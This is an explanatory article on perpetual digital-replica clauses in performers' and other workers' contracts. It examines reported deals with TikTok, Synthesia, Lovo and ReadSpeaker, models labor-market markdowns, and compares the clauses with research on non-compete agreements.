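# Perpetual digital replica rights and labor market power

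## What is a perpetual replica clause, and why compare it with a non-compete?

A perpetual replica clause is a contract term that lets a buyer use a worker's digital replica with no end date. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or likeness that can give performances the person never gave. Most of the debate over these clauses has concerned actors, but the same wording would apply to anyone whose job consists of talking or appearing on a screen.

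Agreeing to a perpetual replica clause may weaken a worker's bargaining power. Economists have the same worry about non-competes, contract terms that bar a worker from joining or starting a competing business for some time after leaving, and they have studied their effect on pay. Nobody has yet measured how replica clauses affect wages, so any claim about the effect rests on economic models or on an analogy with non-competes. The strength of that analogy depends on the details of the clause.

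### The 2023 dispute over background actors

On July 13, 2023, the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA called a strike against the film and television studios, which bargain together through a trade group, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). AMPTP (2023) said that day that it had offered "a groundbreaking AI proposal" to protect actors' likenesses. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told a press conference that the proposal would let studios scan background actors (non-speaking extras), pay them for one day, own the scan, and use it "for the rest of eternity in any project they want" without asking or paying again, as quoted in *Fighting Our Future*, SAG-AFTRA's magazine article on the strike.

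The studios replied the same day. AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023) described the proposal differently. It said a company could use an extra's replica only in the film the extra was hired for. For any other use, the company would need the extra's consent and would have to bargain over a price, with a minimum.

Four days later, SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) repeated the charge but put the pay at half a day's labor. AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), released on July 18, accused the union of distorting the facts. The alliance agreed that making a new performance from someone's likeness requires consent and compensation, and said it had confirmed to the union that this covered extras as well as principal actors.

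Neither side quoted the proposal's wording in these statements, so we can't tell from them who was right. The two sides probably meant different things by consent. According to NPR's *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI* (2023), the studios proposed to ask background actors for permission once, after hiring them, while the union wanted to bargain separately over each use. A studio that collects a signature on the first morning has consent, but an extra who wants the day's work can't easily refuse. Five extras told the reporter that scans had surprised them and that they feared retaliation if they objected.

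The union also had some grounds for suspicion. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) describes an extra whose voucher, the slip that records a day's work, gave the producer permission to use a "simulated likeness and voice."

### What a studio captures, and what the copy can do

Making the copy takes little of the worker's time. Alexandria Rubalcaba, an extra on the Disney+ series *WandaVision*, told NPR that after four weeks the crew sent her to a tractor trailer, where cameras on metal rigs recorded her for about 15 minutes. She moved her hands out and in, and looked scared and surprised. Her union rate was $187 a day. Nobody told her whether the studio would use the copy, and she said she never gave permission for it. Another extra, Dom Lubsey, cheered and made war-cry faces inside a cylinder of small cameras for a television program about basketball.

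A replica can be made without scanning the actor. Recordings are enough to replicate a voice, and SAG-AFTRA warned in 2023 that software could already make new performances from existing footage. This matters for bargaining because a studio that owns an actor's old films already has the material for a replica and needs only the right to use it that way.

The copy can then fill a crowd, speak new lines or appear in a shot the actor never filmed. In one example from the same NPR story, Apple used digital doubles of 20 extras to fill a stadium with what looked like 26,000 people. But Mark Russell, a visual effects supervisor, says in CBS News' *Striking actors and studios fight over control of performers' digital replicas* that in his experience a scan has always stayed within the scene it was made for. He also thought actors had a legitimate reason to want to know where their likeness could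 be used next.

Official definitions of "digital replica" differ slightly. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) uses the term for the recording itself, a video, image or audio track that realistically but falsely depicts someone. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) uses it for the copy of a person's voice or likeness, from which a producer can make any number of recordings. The union's definition is more useful for studying wages, because the buyer's ability to make the next performance without the worker changes the negotiation.

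### The five terms of a clause

A company can own a digital replica without having the right to use it. Under SAG-AFTRA's film and television contracts, an employer owns every replica it makes on a production, but since the union's 2023 agreement it has needed the actor's consent to use one in each new project. "Perpetual" describes only a grant's duration, which is one of at least five terms a contract can settle separately. The others are permitted uses, exclusivity, transferability (the buyer's right to sell or sublicense the replica) and pay. The U.S. Copyright Office found that contracts over performers' identities vary widely, from grants for a single performance or a limited time to exclusive assignments in perpetuity.

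Here is an invented clause, and a mild one:

> For three years, the Studio may use the Performer's digital replica in the film *Harbor Lights*, and will pay the Performer $500 for each scene in which the replica appears. The Performer, but not the Studio, may license the replica to others.

Now change one term at a time and leave the rest as they are.

| Term | Change | What the studio then holds |
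|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three years becomes forever | The right to keep reworking one film. It can recut *Harbor Lights* in 2050, at $500 a scene, and do nothing else with the copy. |
| Permitted uses | One film becomes any production | A stand-in for the performer across everything it makes for three years, still at $500 a scene. |
| Exclusivity (of the replica) | The performer may no longer license it to others | The same use as before, plus the power to keep the copy away from rivals. The performer can still act for them in person. |
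| Transferability | The studio may sell or sublicense its right | Something it can pass on along with the film, to a company the performer didn't choose. |
| Pay | A single $500 covers every scene (a buy-out) | Free additional scenes. The hundredth costs nothing in performer's fees. |

A perpetual term causes problems mainly when combined with other terms. If a studio pays a performer $500 once for the right to use her replica in anything, forever, it gets a permanent substitute for her. If that right is also transferable, the studio can compete with her in selling her likeness.

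On this reading, the July 2023 dispute was mostly about uses and pay. Crabtree-Ireland described a buy-out covering unlimited uses for an unlimited time. He also said the company would own the scan, which suggests it could transfer the rights, but he didn't mention exclusivity. In its denial, AMPTP said that free use was limited to one film and that any other use required a new bargain. It named no end date, but one would hardly have mattered with uses that narrow.

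When the permitted uses are broad, how long the rights last matters a great deal, because the parties set the price before anyone knows what the performer will be worth. CBS News raised the case of a bit player who becomes a star after a studio has acquired her likeness from an early film. The U.S. Copyright Office was similarly concerned that people with little bargaining power or knowledge may lose control of their personas for long periods through a decision made early in their careers.

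Grants this broad already exist outside scripted film. Mundy-Jackson, in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, cites the release that *America's Got Talent* contestants sign, which gives up their publicity rights (control over commercial use of their identity) in perpetuity and covers media not yet invented. He asks what would happen if the holders of such grants used them to make replicas, or transferred them to someone who did.

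### Labor market power and the markdown

Suppose an employer cuts everyone's pay by 1%. In the textbook competitive market all its workers leave at once for equivalent jobs elsewhere. In practice most of them stay, because looking for work takes effort, or the other job is across town, or there isn't another job. An employer in that position has labor market power, or monopsony: it can pay less than a worker's output is worth because the worker has few other buyers. The gap between what the output is worth to the buyer and what the worker gets is the markdown. (Some papers use the word for the ratio of the two instead.)

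A standard formula connects the two ideas:

**wage = value of output × e / (1 + e)**

Here e is the elasticity of labor supply to that one employer, the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. A high e means workers readily join or leave over small differences in pay.

The formula follows from a trade-off that the economist Townsend describes for a single firm. A raise attracts more workers, and the firm earns something on each of them, but it must also give the raise to people who would have worked for the old wage. It stops raising pay when the gain equals the cost. If p is the value of one worker's output, w is the wage, L is the number of workers and L′ is the number of extra workers that an extra dollar of pay attracts, the firm stops where (p − w) × L′ = L. Since e is w × L′ / L, rearranging gives w = p × e / (1 + e).

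If e = 4, the worker gets 80% of the value of output, and the markdown is 20%. A firm with 100 workers who each produce $250 a day would therefore pay each of them $200. The firm has no reason to pay more, because a 1% raise would cost $200 a day ($2 for each of the 100 workers) and bring in four new workers who would add about the same amount in profit ($50 each). If the same workers found it harder to leave and e fell to 2, the wage would drop to about $167, even though they were just as productive.

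Estimates of the real figure vary a lot. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of earlier statistical reviews, reports a median e of 1.4 from studies that relate employment directly to wages. At that level, workers would be paid 58% of the value of what they produce. Corrected estimates put wages about 12% below that value, which corresponds to an e of roughly 7. Neither estimate is specific to performers.

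Workers at the same employer don't all face the same markdown. *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (2024) applies the formula to each group of workers separately, and the group whose labor supply responds less to pay earns less for identical work. An unknown extra and a star on the same set could therefore face very different markdowns.

The formula fits Hollywood only loosely. In the model, the employer alone sets the wage, whereas extras have a union minimum and stars negotiate individually. But a minimum day rate doesn't guarantee a minimum price for the digital replica unless the contract sets one.

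### The comparison, and the obvious objection

A non-compete can lower e, the elasticity of labor supply to the firm. *How has labour market power evolved?* (2021) includes legal restrictions on mobility among the reasons this supply can be inelastic, and a non-compete is one such restriction. A worker who can't join a rival is less likely to quit over a pay cut, so her employer can cut her pay further. Her outside option, the best she can get if the present negotiation fails, is limited to jobs at firms that don't compete with her employer.

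The argument for treating a perpetual replica clause like a non-compete is that both weaken the worker's bargaining power, which depends on how well each side can do without the other. A non-compete makes it harder for the worker to do without the employer, while a replica clause makes it easier for the employer to do without the worker. If a performer asks too much for a sequel, the studio can use her replica instead. If the studio may also sublicense the replica, rival studios have the same alternative, so fewer of them need to bid for her time, much as under a non-compete. In some respects she is worse off, because a non-compete eventually expires and the old employer has to manage without her while it lasts. With a perpetual replica, the studio can keep getting performances from her after she leaves.

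A replica clause, by contrast, doesn't stop anyone from taking another job. An extra who is scanned one day can work for a different studio the next. In its July 2023 list of demands, SAG-AFTRA objected to option periods that keep series regulars from other employment between seasons, and to hiring practices that leave guest stars "held off the market, unable to take other work." Those practices restrain workers in roughly the way a non-compete does. The union listed its AI complaint separately, and that complaint concerned replicas taking over most of the work.

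The objection is that the clause lowers the value of output in the formula without changing e. If a copy can do the job for nothing, a live day on set is worth less to the studio, even if a thousand studios are competing for actors. The actor would lose income to a cheap substitute, as workers sometimes do to a machine, without any buyer gaining monopsony power. The difference matters for policy because adding buyers helps against monopsony but does little about a cheap substitute.

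The objection is convincing for a non-exclusive clause with narrow uses. It is weaker where the studio has exclusive rights to the replica, because the performer can still act for a rival in person but can never license her replica to one. How much she loses depends on how much of her income would have come from the replica. A background actor in 2023 would probably have lost very little, but a voice actor whose clients would rather use her replica than book a session could lose most of her income.

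## Who has signed away a replica, and for how much?

In most of the replica deals with a known price, actors licensed a copy of themselves for one or three years and received between $500 and roughly $5,000. Contracts that grant perpetual rights to a person's likeness tend to be standard releases that don't price the replica separately. There is therefore almost no direct evidence on how much more buyers pay to keep a replica permanently.

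The best-known disputes don't help much with this question, because in several of them the worker says she never agreed to the use. A voice actor who hears herself in a product she knew nothing about has a serious complaint. But if she's right, the problem is a broken promise or a missing license, and better contract terms wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

### Actors who became stock avatars

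A stock avatar is a digital replica that a company keeps in a catalog for customers to choose and script. *He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok* (2025), a New York Times article, describes the case of Scott Jacqmein, a 52-year-old actor in Dallas who came to acting from nursing. In 2024 he licensed his likeness to TikTok, through an outside agency, for $750 and a trip to the Bay Area. TikTok lists the avatar as "Steve" and lets advertisers use it for free. Jacqmein gets no royalties. Friends have seen the avatar promote an insurance-quote marketplace, a horoscope app and a puzzle app, the last in Spanish, which Jacqmein doesn't speak.

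The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, covers three more actors in similar deals. The two articles give these terms.

| Worker | Buyer | Duration | Permitted uses | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Jacqmein, Dallas | TikTok, through an agency | One year, according to the agency | Ads within TikTok's guidelines, plus use by "third parties" | $750 and a trip |
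| Tracy Fetter, Bay Area | TikTok, through an agency | Renewable; length not reported | Ads within TikTok's guidelines | Under $1,000 |
| Unnamed performer | TikTok | Not reported | Ads within TikTok's guidelines | $500 |
| Adam Coy, New York | A company called MCM | One year | Anything except pornography, alcohol and tobacco | $1,000 |
| Connor Yeates, Britain | Synthesia, a maker of AI video | Three years | Not reported | €4,600 |
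| Simon Lee, South Korea | Not reported | Not reported | Broad enough to cover ads for health cures | Not reported |

Whether these prices are low depends on the comparison. AFP describes the typical job as half a day in front of a green screen. If Coy's job was typical, he made $1,000 in half a day, more than five times what a union extra on *WandaVision* earned for a full day. He called it "decent money for little work." Fetter, a fine artist and occasional comedian, earned less per hour. She drove to an apartment complex three times with changes of clothes and filmed herself at home in ten more sessions.

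Jacqmein's fee looks much lower when compared with how widely his replica was used. Rafael Villegas, a director at a Dallas talent agency, told the Times that actors without an agent often earn $300 to $1,000 for a commercial, and that actors with one can get $2,500 or more on a nonunion job. Jacqmein therefore got about what an actor without an agent earns for one commercial, but his friends noticed ads for three businesses. That works out to $250 per business, which is below the bottom of Villegas's range, and he gets nothing more for any further ads.

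Jacqmein didn't necessarily lose the difference. Yaniv Moore, who runs Tarzo, an advertising technology company in Tel Aviv that has used TikTok's avatars, said the avatars weren't necessarily taking money from performers because his firm had at times paid actors $20 to $50 to record a video. An advertiser who would otherwise buy a $20 video, or no video, would not have paid Jacqmein $2,500. But some actors were earning those small fees, and Moore also said that avatars were faster and cheaper than working with actors. He was surprised to learn that the performers behind the avatars got no royalties.

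The actors mostly regret losing control of their avatars. Most of the performers who spoke to the Times had expected their avatars to stay on TikTok, and were surprised to learn that their contracts allowed their use in other products of its owner, ByteDance, such as the video editor CapCut. The contract didn't name CapCut but apparently covered it with the phrase "third parties", a transferability term that someone without an agent could easily miss. TikTok said the contracts stated their terms clearly.

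Some buyers ignored the limits that existed. An advertiser put Jacqmein's avatar on YouTube to sell a "male performance" supplement, apparently in breach of TikTok's rules, and YouTube took the video down when he complained. Lee's replica, sometimes presented as a surgeon or a gynecologist, recommended lemon balm tea for weight loss, and his contract prevented him from getting the videos removed. Coy's partner's mother came across his avatar claiming to be from the future and announcing disasters, a use his contract allowed. Yeates, who was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he took the Synthesia job, discovered that his avatar had promoted Ibrahim Traoré, who came to power in Burkina Faso in a coup. Synthesia said its moderators had missed a few videos and that it has since changed its procedures.

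Still, a license that expires lets the actor bargain again. Fetter is happy with the arrangement and expects to renew. Jacqmein now has an agent and wishes he had asked for more money and a say over the products. If his license does last a year, he can ask for both next time, knowing what the avatar has been used to sell. Under a perpetual replica clause, the $750 would have been his only payment.

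### How much fame changes the price

In China, people can offer their faces for sale to producers of short AI-generated dramas and ads, at a price they choose. According to *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026), applicants upload photographs, verify their identity, and sign an authorization that specifies how the buyer can use their likeness. An ordinary person's face can cost about 100 yuan ($15) for one short video, although some platforms set a minimum of 500 yuan. Professional actors may charge several thousand yuan, and some listings reach 10,000.

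These licenses are narrow compared with what a clause could cover, and the prices for unknown people are still tiny. They are also only asking prices. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) reports that the companies promise high income quickly but users gain little, which suggests that many of the faces on offer don't sell often. The supply of ordinary faces is enormous, and a drama producer who needs a passerby has little reason to prefer one to another.

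Vargas (2026), in *AI dramas need actors*, warns that these narrow contracts may offer limited protection once a likeness leaves the marketplace. A seller who licensed her likeness for one video at 100 yuan would have to find any second video, and whoever made it, before she could charge for it.

Famous actors, by contrast, sell a likeness that no one else can supply. Lawrence Ng, a 62-year-old Hong Kong actor, sold his image rights to a production company for an upcoming film, according to AsiaOne's *Lawrence Ng sells image rights to AI film, gets paid without acting* (2026). The company used AI to recreate him at the age of 20, and he told reporters he was satisfied with the result. Ng couldn't have played the part in person, so the replica probably didn't replace any acting work, and the payment was extra income for him.

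Stars can also refuse. GadgetBond's *Nicolas Cage says he's not an AI-friendly actor* (2026) reports that Cage says he declined to sign an AI waiver for the Amazon series *Spider-Noir* and probably won't work with Amazon again. Whether that would be his choice or Amazon's, he would have one fewer buyer for his work. Cage can presumably do without Amazon. But if the large studios all asked for the same waiver, an actor who refused it would quickly run out of buyers, and that would be a monopsony problem even if no studio made a replica.

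### Contracts that take the likeness forever

The *America's Got Talent* release is still the clearest public example of a perpetual grant, and it is good evidence that people sign such terms. It doesn't show what those rights are worth, because contestants give them up to appear on the show and receive no separate fee for them.

*Clone Wars* (Murphy, 2026), slides from a talk by an advertising lawyer, gives a joking but believable explanation for why buyers ask for such broad rights. At the start of every project, the client doesn't know what he wants, so his lawyers hedge and "ask for the moon." Murphy's sample clause, headed "A Moonshot," grants the client unlimited use of the performer's name, likeness, voice, performance and persona, altered however the client likes, "in perpetuity throughout the universe."

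If that's how these clauses usually come about, many companies hold perpetual rights they had no plan to use. This is encouraging for workers negotiating now, because a buyer with no plan for the replica should give up the right to it for little in return. But anyone who signed years ago, before replicas were practical, gave the buyer rights that have since become more valuable, and the buyer owes nothing extra for them.

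Similar language appears in contracts written for AI. Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer who has advised people with such contracts, told AFP that a major red flag was "broad, perpetual and irrevocable language" giving a company unrestricted use of someone's voice and likeness. She said contracts often include worldwide, unlimited rights with no way to withdraw. This is a lawyer's impression, and people presumably consult a lawyer when something is wrong with their contract, so these terms may be less common in contracts generally.

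According to Mundy-Jackson, the NCAA, which runs American college sports, argued in litigation that it couldn't pay current or former players because it owned their likeness rights in perpetuity. The case wasn't about AI replicas, but a studio with a broad enough release could make the same argument to an actor whose replica it wanted to use in 2040.

Very long grants can be lucrative. Mundy-Jackson cites the basketball player LeBron James, whose lifetime deal with Nike is worth about $1 billion, roughly twice what he has earned from playing in the NBA. The deal isn't a replica clause, but it suggests that people get little for permanent rights when they have little bargaining power, and that the length of a grant doesn't by itself make it cheap.

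### Recordings that became someone else's product

In 2018 a man representing the Chinese Institute of Acoustics emailed Bev Standing, a Canadian voice artist, to offer her a text-to-speech job for "a few thousand bucks." She told Beeby and Anderson for the podcast *Twenty Thousand Hertz* that he said it was for a translation app. She had to read 10,000 sentences, many of them gibberish, in the same flat tone and at the same time each day, which took about three months. If a few thousand means $3,000, she earned 30 cents a sentence.

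Friends and relatives later began sending Standing TikTok videos that used her voice, which had become the app's default text-to-speech voice in North America. Nobody has established how TikTok got it. Standing sued in May 2021, and TikTok changed the voice about two weeks later. Kastrenakes reported in *TikTok settles lawsuit with actress over its original text-to-speech voice* that the two sides settled that September. Her lawyer couldn't disclose the payment, but he said TikTok would license her voice and could decide whether to use it.

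Standing's worries at the time are more relevant to wages than the settlement is. She feared that clients would turn her down because listeners would recognize her as the TikTok voice. She also pointed out that if she were the national voice of Pepsi and someone sold her replica to Coke, she could get sued. A performer who doesn't control her own replica can't guarantee an advertiser that no rival will have her voice. She could therefore lose buyers without ever having agreed to avoid them, which is about as close as any of these cases comes to the effect of a non-compete. This was only a fear, though, and the publicity also brought her work, as when a record label wanted her on a recording and asked for the TikTok voice.

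Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors, say they got explicit promises about how their recordings would be used. They sold the recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr to anonymous buyers who, they allege, worked for Lovo, a company that sells AI voices by subscription. Lehrman's buyer told him the scripts were for internal, academic research and confirmed that nobody would use them for anything else. Sage's buyer said hers were test scripts for radio ads. The actors later heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating part of a podcast about the Hollywood strikes. They allege that Lovo was selling copies of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman."

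Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400, according to the facts set out in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), the federal judge's ruling on whether the case could proceed. (BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* puts Sage's pay at $800.) The actors say that voice-over projects pay hundreds to thousands of dollars, so these were ordinary fees for a recording with restricted use. They aren't evidence of a replica's price, because on the actors' account nobody was buying one. Nor are the few thousand dollars Standing received, since she believed she was selling a voice for one app.

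Lovo said that its use of the recordings was "fully permissioned" and that sales of the two voices were negligible. In July 2025 Judge Oetken dismissed most of the federal trademark and copyright claims but let others proceed, including claims for breach of contract and under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws. He took the actors' facts as true, as judges do at that stage. Lovo had argued that the alleged contracts were invalid because New York requires a written agreement for a promise that can't be carried out within a year, and a limit on how a buyer may use a recording has no end date. Oetken found that the Fiverr messages appeared to meet the writing requirement. That's useful for freelancers, who usually have messages with a client but seldom a formal contract.

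The actors may not get paid even if they win that argument. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which ends in liquidation, and Oetken paused the case in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, a small amount to divide among the plaintiffs in a class action.

Larger companies now face similar suits. Book narrators and others allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems, and both companies have asked judges to dismiss the cases (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). A California judge has allowed David Greene, a former NPR host, to proceed against Google over an AI voice in its NotebookLM product (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). These plaintiffs object to uses they say they never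 licensed, so a ban on perpetual replica clauses would not help them.

Gayanne Potter's case is the hardest to classify. Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish speech technology company. She told the BBC that the company had said the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning software (*'Stop using my voice'*). Two years later, a friend sent her a link to "Iona," a text-to-speech voice ReadSpeaker was selling. In 2025 she learned that the train operator ScotRail was using Iona for its onboard announcements.

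ReadSpeaker says it has a "very clear contract" that lets it use synthesized voices for businesses, according to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*. The story also cites correspondence in which the company seems to have assured Potter's agents that it "would never sell" the recordings to anyone else. Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, writes that Potter didn't know her contract allowed the sale. If that's right, the problem lies in the contract's terms, which allowed broad uses and let the company pass the synthesized voice on to customers. She signed it when few people would have thought to put a price on either right.

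Britain's data protection regulator told Potter that her case was beyond its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data. She offered to record ScotRail's announcements herself, saying she would at least know how to pronounce Milngavie.

### Workers outside entertainment

In December 2025, while Iona was still on sale, ScotRail introduced a new AI announcer made from the voice of one of its own staff, Vannessa Sloan, who works in its customer information team. Russell's *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row* reports that eight employees recorded samples, and that Sloan then spent 18 studio sessions recording words, sounds and station names. ScotRail called the new system "ethically produced," and since Sloan evidently took part knowingly, that's a fair contrast with Potter's account of Iona. But Russell doesn't mention whether Sloan got extra pay or whether ScotRail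 can keep using the voice if she leaves, the two facts that would be most useful for judging her bargaining position.

Making a replica of an ordinary employee used to be too much trouble. Standing's replica took three months of reading aloud. Craig Brommers, the chief marketing officer of the clothing company American Eagle, told the Times that he created his TikTok avatar by talking to a camera for five to seven minutes about anything, such as his breakfast. Many office workers have given their employers more footage than that in recorded video calls.

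Bored Panda's *AI Clone Replaces Employee* relays an anonymous post from November 2026 that shows what could follow. The writer described recording a library of training videos for a company, then finding an AI instructor with their own face and voice. According to the post, the company eliminated the job and tied the severance pay to rights in the employee's likeness. Nobody has verified the story, so it isn't reliable evidence, but the bargaining position it describes would be worse than that of any actor above. A worker who has just lost her income would be negotiating while she needs money for next month's rent, and the only bidder for her replica would be the company that has already replaced her.

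The company probably didn't need a clause to own the training videos, because American copyright law generally gives an employer what its employees produce as part of their jobs. But it would still need the right to make a replica from them, as a studio would with an actor's old films, which would explain why it wanted a signature. A university that owns its recorded lectures would be in much the same position if it wanted a replica of the professor to teach next year's course.

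An employer that only wants to copy how someone works may not need their consent. Suppose a company trains a support chatbot on ten years of an employee's chat logs. The chatbot has a different name and no face, but it resolves complaints the way she did. It isn't a digital replica, because nobody could identify her from it. The logs most likely belonged to the company already. She may lose as much income as a voice actor replaced by a replica would, but she has no likeness to withhold. For most office and call-center work, employers seem more likely to replace people this way than with a talking copy of the employee, and limits on replica clauses wouldn't apply.

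Fashion models do have a likeness to withhold, and New York's Fashion Workers Act already regulates replicas of them. But a buyer may not need any particular face. The August 2025 issue of *Vogue* carried a Guess advertisement with a synthetic, an AI-generated model not recognizable as any real person. Moore expects advertisers to move toward avatars that aren't based on real people too, partly to avoid arguments over royalties. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia told AFP in April 2025 that real people were still more expressive than anything AI could generate. Even if that remains true, an anonymous model or actor can't charge much more for a replica than a synthetic costs to make, unless the synthetic is worse at selling clothes.

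### How common are perpetual clauses?

No survey appears to show how many workers have signed a perpetual replica clause or what they got for it. Liam Budd, an official at the British performers' union Equity, called Potter's case "one example of many," but he was describing replicas made without full or informed consent, and he gave no count. Figures on ordinary buy-outs wouldn't settle the question, because a buy-out may cover every future showing of a recording without including the right to make a new performance from it.

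These individual cases aren't a representative sample. Reporters and courts mostly hear from unhappy people, and Fetter is the only avatar performer above who sounds pleased. Settlements like Standing's don't disclose the price, and the actors who disclosed theirs were mostly at the start of their careers or short of money. These cases don't show what an established actor with a good agent gets for a perpetual grant, or whether the agent would allow one.

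AFP reports that fees for avatars vary with the length of the contract, and Yeates's €4,600 for three years comes to about €1,530 a year. If his replica stayed equally useful forever, permanent rights to it might be worth roughly €30,700, the single payment equal in value to €1,530 every year at an interest rate of 5%. A buyer might expect the replica to lose value quickly, because faces go out of date and software improves. Discounting at 20% a year instead lowers the payment to about €7,700.

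Even the lower figure is well above what Yeates got, and above the "few thousand euros" that AFP gives as the top of the range for these contracts. On these assumptions, a buyer who pays an ordinary avatar fee and adds "in perpetuity" to the contract would get most of the later years for nothing. To find out whether buyers do this, one would need to compare what the same company pays similar performers for contracts with and without an end date.

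## What do non-competes do to pay and mobility?

Nobody has made that comparison for replica clauses. Economists have made many like it for non-competes, but their findings are evidence about replica clauses only by analogy. Stricter enforcement of non-competes seems to lower average pay by a few percent and make workers change jobs less often, and some of the workers who lose pay never signed one. The effect on people who do sign is less clear. Some signers, mostly well-paid ones, appear to earn more than similar workers who didn't sign.

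### Who signs, and who bargains

For *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021) surveyed 11,505 American workers and job seekers in 2014. They estimate that 18% had a non-compete at the time and 38% had agreed to one at some point. These estimates involve some guesswork because nearly 30% of respondents didn't know whether they had one, usually because they had never heard of non-competes. The share with a current non-compete would be about 15% if none of those people had signed one and about 45% if all of them had.

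Employers report wider use than workers do. In a 2017 survey of 634 private firms, cited in a guide from the think tank EIG (2023), 32% used non-competes for all their employees and 49% used them for at least some. Part of the gap may exist because workers don't know what they signed. Among people in the 2014 survey who had ever agreed to a non-compete, 9% had at some point discovered that they had signed one without knowing it.

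Non-competes are most common among engineers and computer specialists, at about 35%. But 13% of workers earning under $40,000 a year also had one, and few of them can have known any trade secrets worth protecting.

Only 10% of workers who signed non-competes tried to negotiate the terms or asked for something in return, and only 11% thought they would still have been hired if they had refused. One respondent, who needed the job, wrote: "i wasn't trying to make any waves on the first day." Starr later told a U.S. Senate committee that 86% of signers said their employer had promised them nothing for signing. He also pointed out that the original job offer might already have included some extra pay for it.

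If workers receive extra pay for agreeing to a non-compete, it should go to those who knew about the non-compete when they accepted the job. Starr and colleagues found roughly this pattern. About 61% of signers learned of the non-compete before accepting, and they earned 9.7% more than similar workers without one. More than 30% learned of it only after accepting, and they earned no more than workers without one. These late learners were also less satisfied with their jobs, and a quarter of them said they would have reconsidered the offer if they had known.

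A worker can plausibly get paid for accepting a non-compete only while she can still turn the job down. But employers who disclose a non-compete early may also be better employers in other ways, and the survey can't rule this out. The researchers calculated that unmeasured differences between the groups could account for the whole 9.7% even if they were only about a quarter as important as the measured ones, such as education and occupation. Early disclosure may well raise pay, but 9.7% is a poor estimate of how much.

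Disclosure also doesn't stop non-competes from lowering pay. In states where courts enforce them more readily, signers earned relatively less, whether they learned of the clause early or late.

Workers were most likely to negotiate when they had to sign a non-compete before a promotion or raise. In that group 31% negotiated, compared with 12% of those who got early notice and 6% of those who got late notice. By analogy, an actor whose studio wants her back for a second season is in the best position to negotiate a replica clause, and an extra who first sees the clause on the morning of the shoot is in the worst.

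### When states change the law

Comparing workers who signed non-competes with those who didn't fails to isolate the contract's effect, because employers choose whom to ask. A software engineer with a non-compete probably earns more than a cook without one, for reasons unrelated to the contract. Many economists therefore study changes in non-compete law, which affect workers whether or not their employer chose to ask them to sign.

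Oregon banned non-competes for hourly workers in 2008. *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Lipsitz and Starr, 2022) estimated the ban's effect on hourly workers' wages using difference-in-differences. These workers made up 67% of the state's working population, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, where Starr teaches.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose the average hourly wage in Oregon was $14.00 before the ban and $15.40 a few years after it, a rise of 10%. We can't credit the ban with all of that, because wages usually rise anyway, so we compare it with the rise for hourly workers in states that didn't change their laws, which was 7.5% over the same years. The first difference is each group's change over time. The second is the gap between those changes, 2.5 percentage points, which is the estimated effect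 of the ban.

The method assumes that without the ban, wages in Oregon would have grown as they did in the other states. Researchers can check whether wages grew at similar rates before the law changed, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The ban took effect just as a severe recession began. If the recession was milder in Oregon than in the comparison states, some of the apparent gain came from that difference.

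Lipsitz and Starr found that the ban raised hourly wages by 2% to 3% on average. The effect grew over the first five years, which is why ProMarket's summary of the study gives a gain of up to 6%. About one in seven hourly workers sign non-competes, so if only signers benefited, their average gain would be about seven times as large, or 14% to 21%. Lipsitz and Starr treat this as an upper limit, because some of the gain probably went to workers who hadn't signed one.

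Other economists have made similar comparisons elsewhere. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) studied Hawaii's ban for technology workers. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2023) covered every state from 1991 to 2014. *The Early Labor Market Impacts of Minnesota’s 2023 Non-Compete Enforcement Ban* (Narayan and Nunn, 2025) compares Minnesota, the newest case, with the earlier ones.

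| Change in the law | Pay | Job changes | When an effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's ban for hourly workers | Up 2–3% | Up 17% | About three years for pay, sooner for job changes |
| Hawaii's ban for technology workers | Up 4.2% for new hires, 0.7% for all | Departures up 11% | Within a year |
| A large increase in enforceability, from 73 changes across the states | Down 1.7% | Moves within an industry down 3.8%, where non-competes are common | Two to three years |
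| Minnesota's ban on new non-competes | No detectable change | No detectable change | Data cover about a year |

The two Hawaiian pay figures are consistent because the ban applied only to new contracts, and people who had already signed non-competes were still bound by them. But Hawaii's technology industry is small, so one or two large employers could have affected the result.

The broadest evidence comes from Johnson and colleagues, who scored each state every year on seven legal questions, such as whether an employer can enforce a non-compete against someone it fired. They scaled the total to run from 0 in North Dakota, which bans non-competes, to 1 in Florida, which enforces them most strictly.

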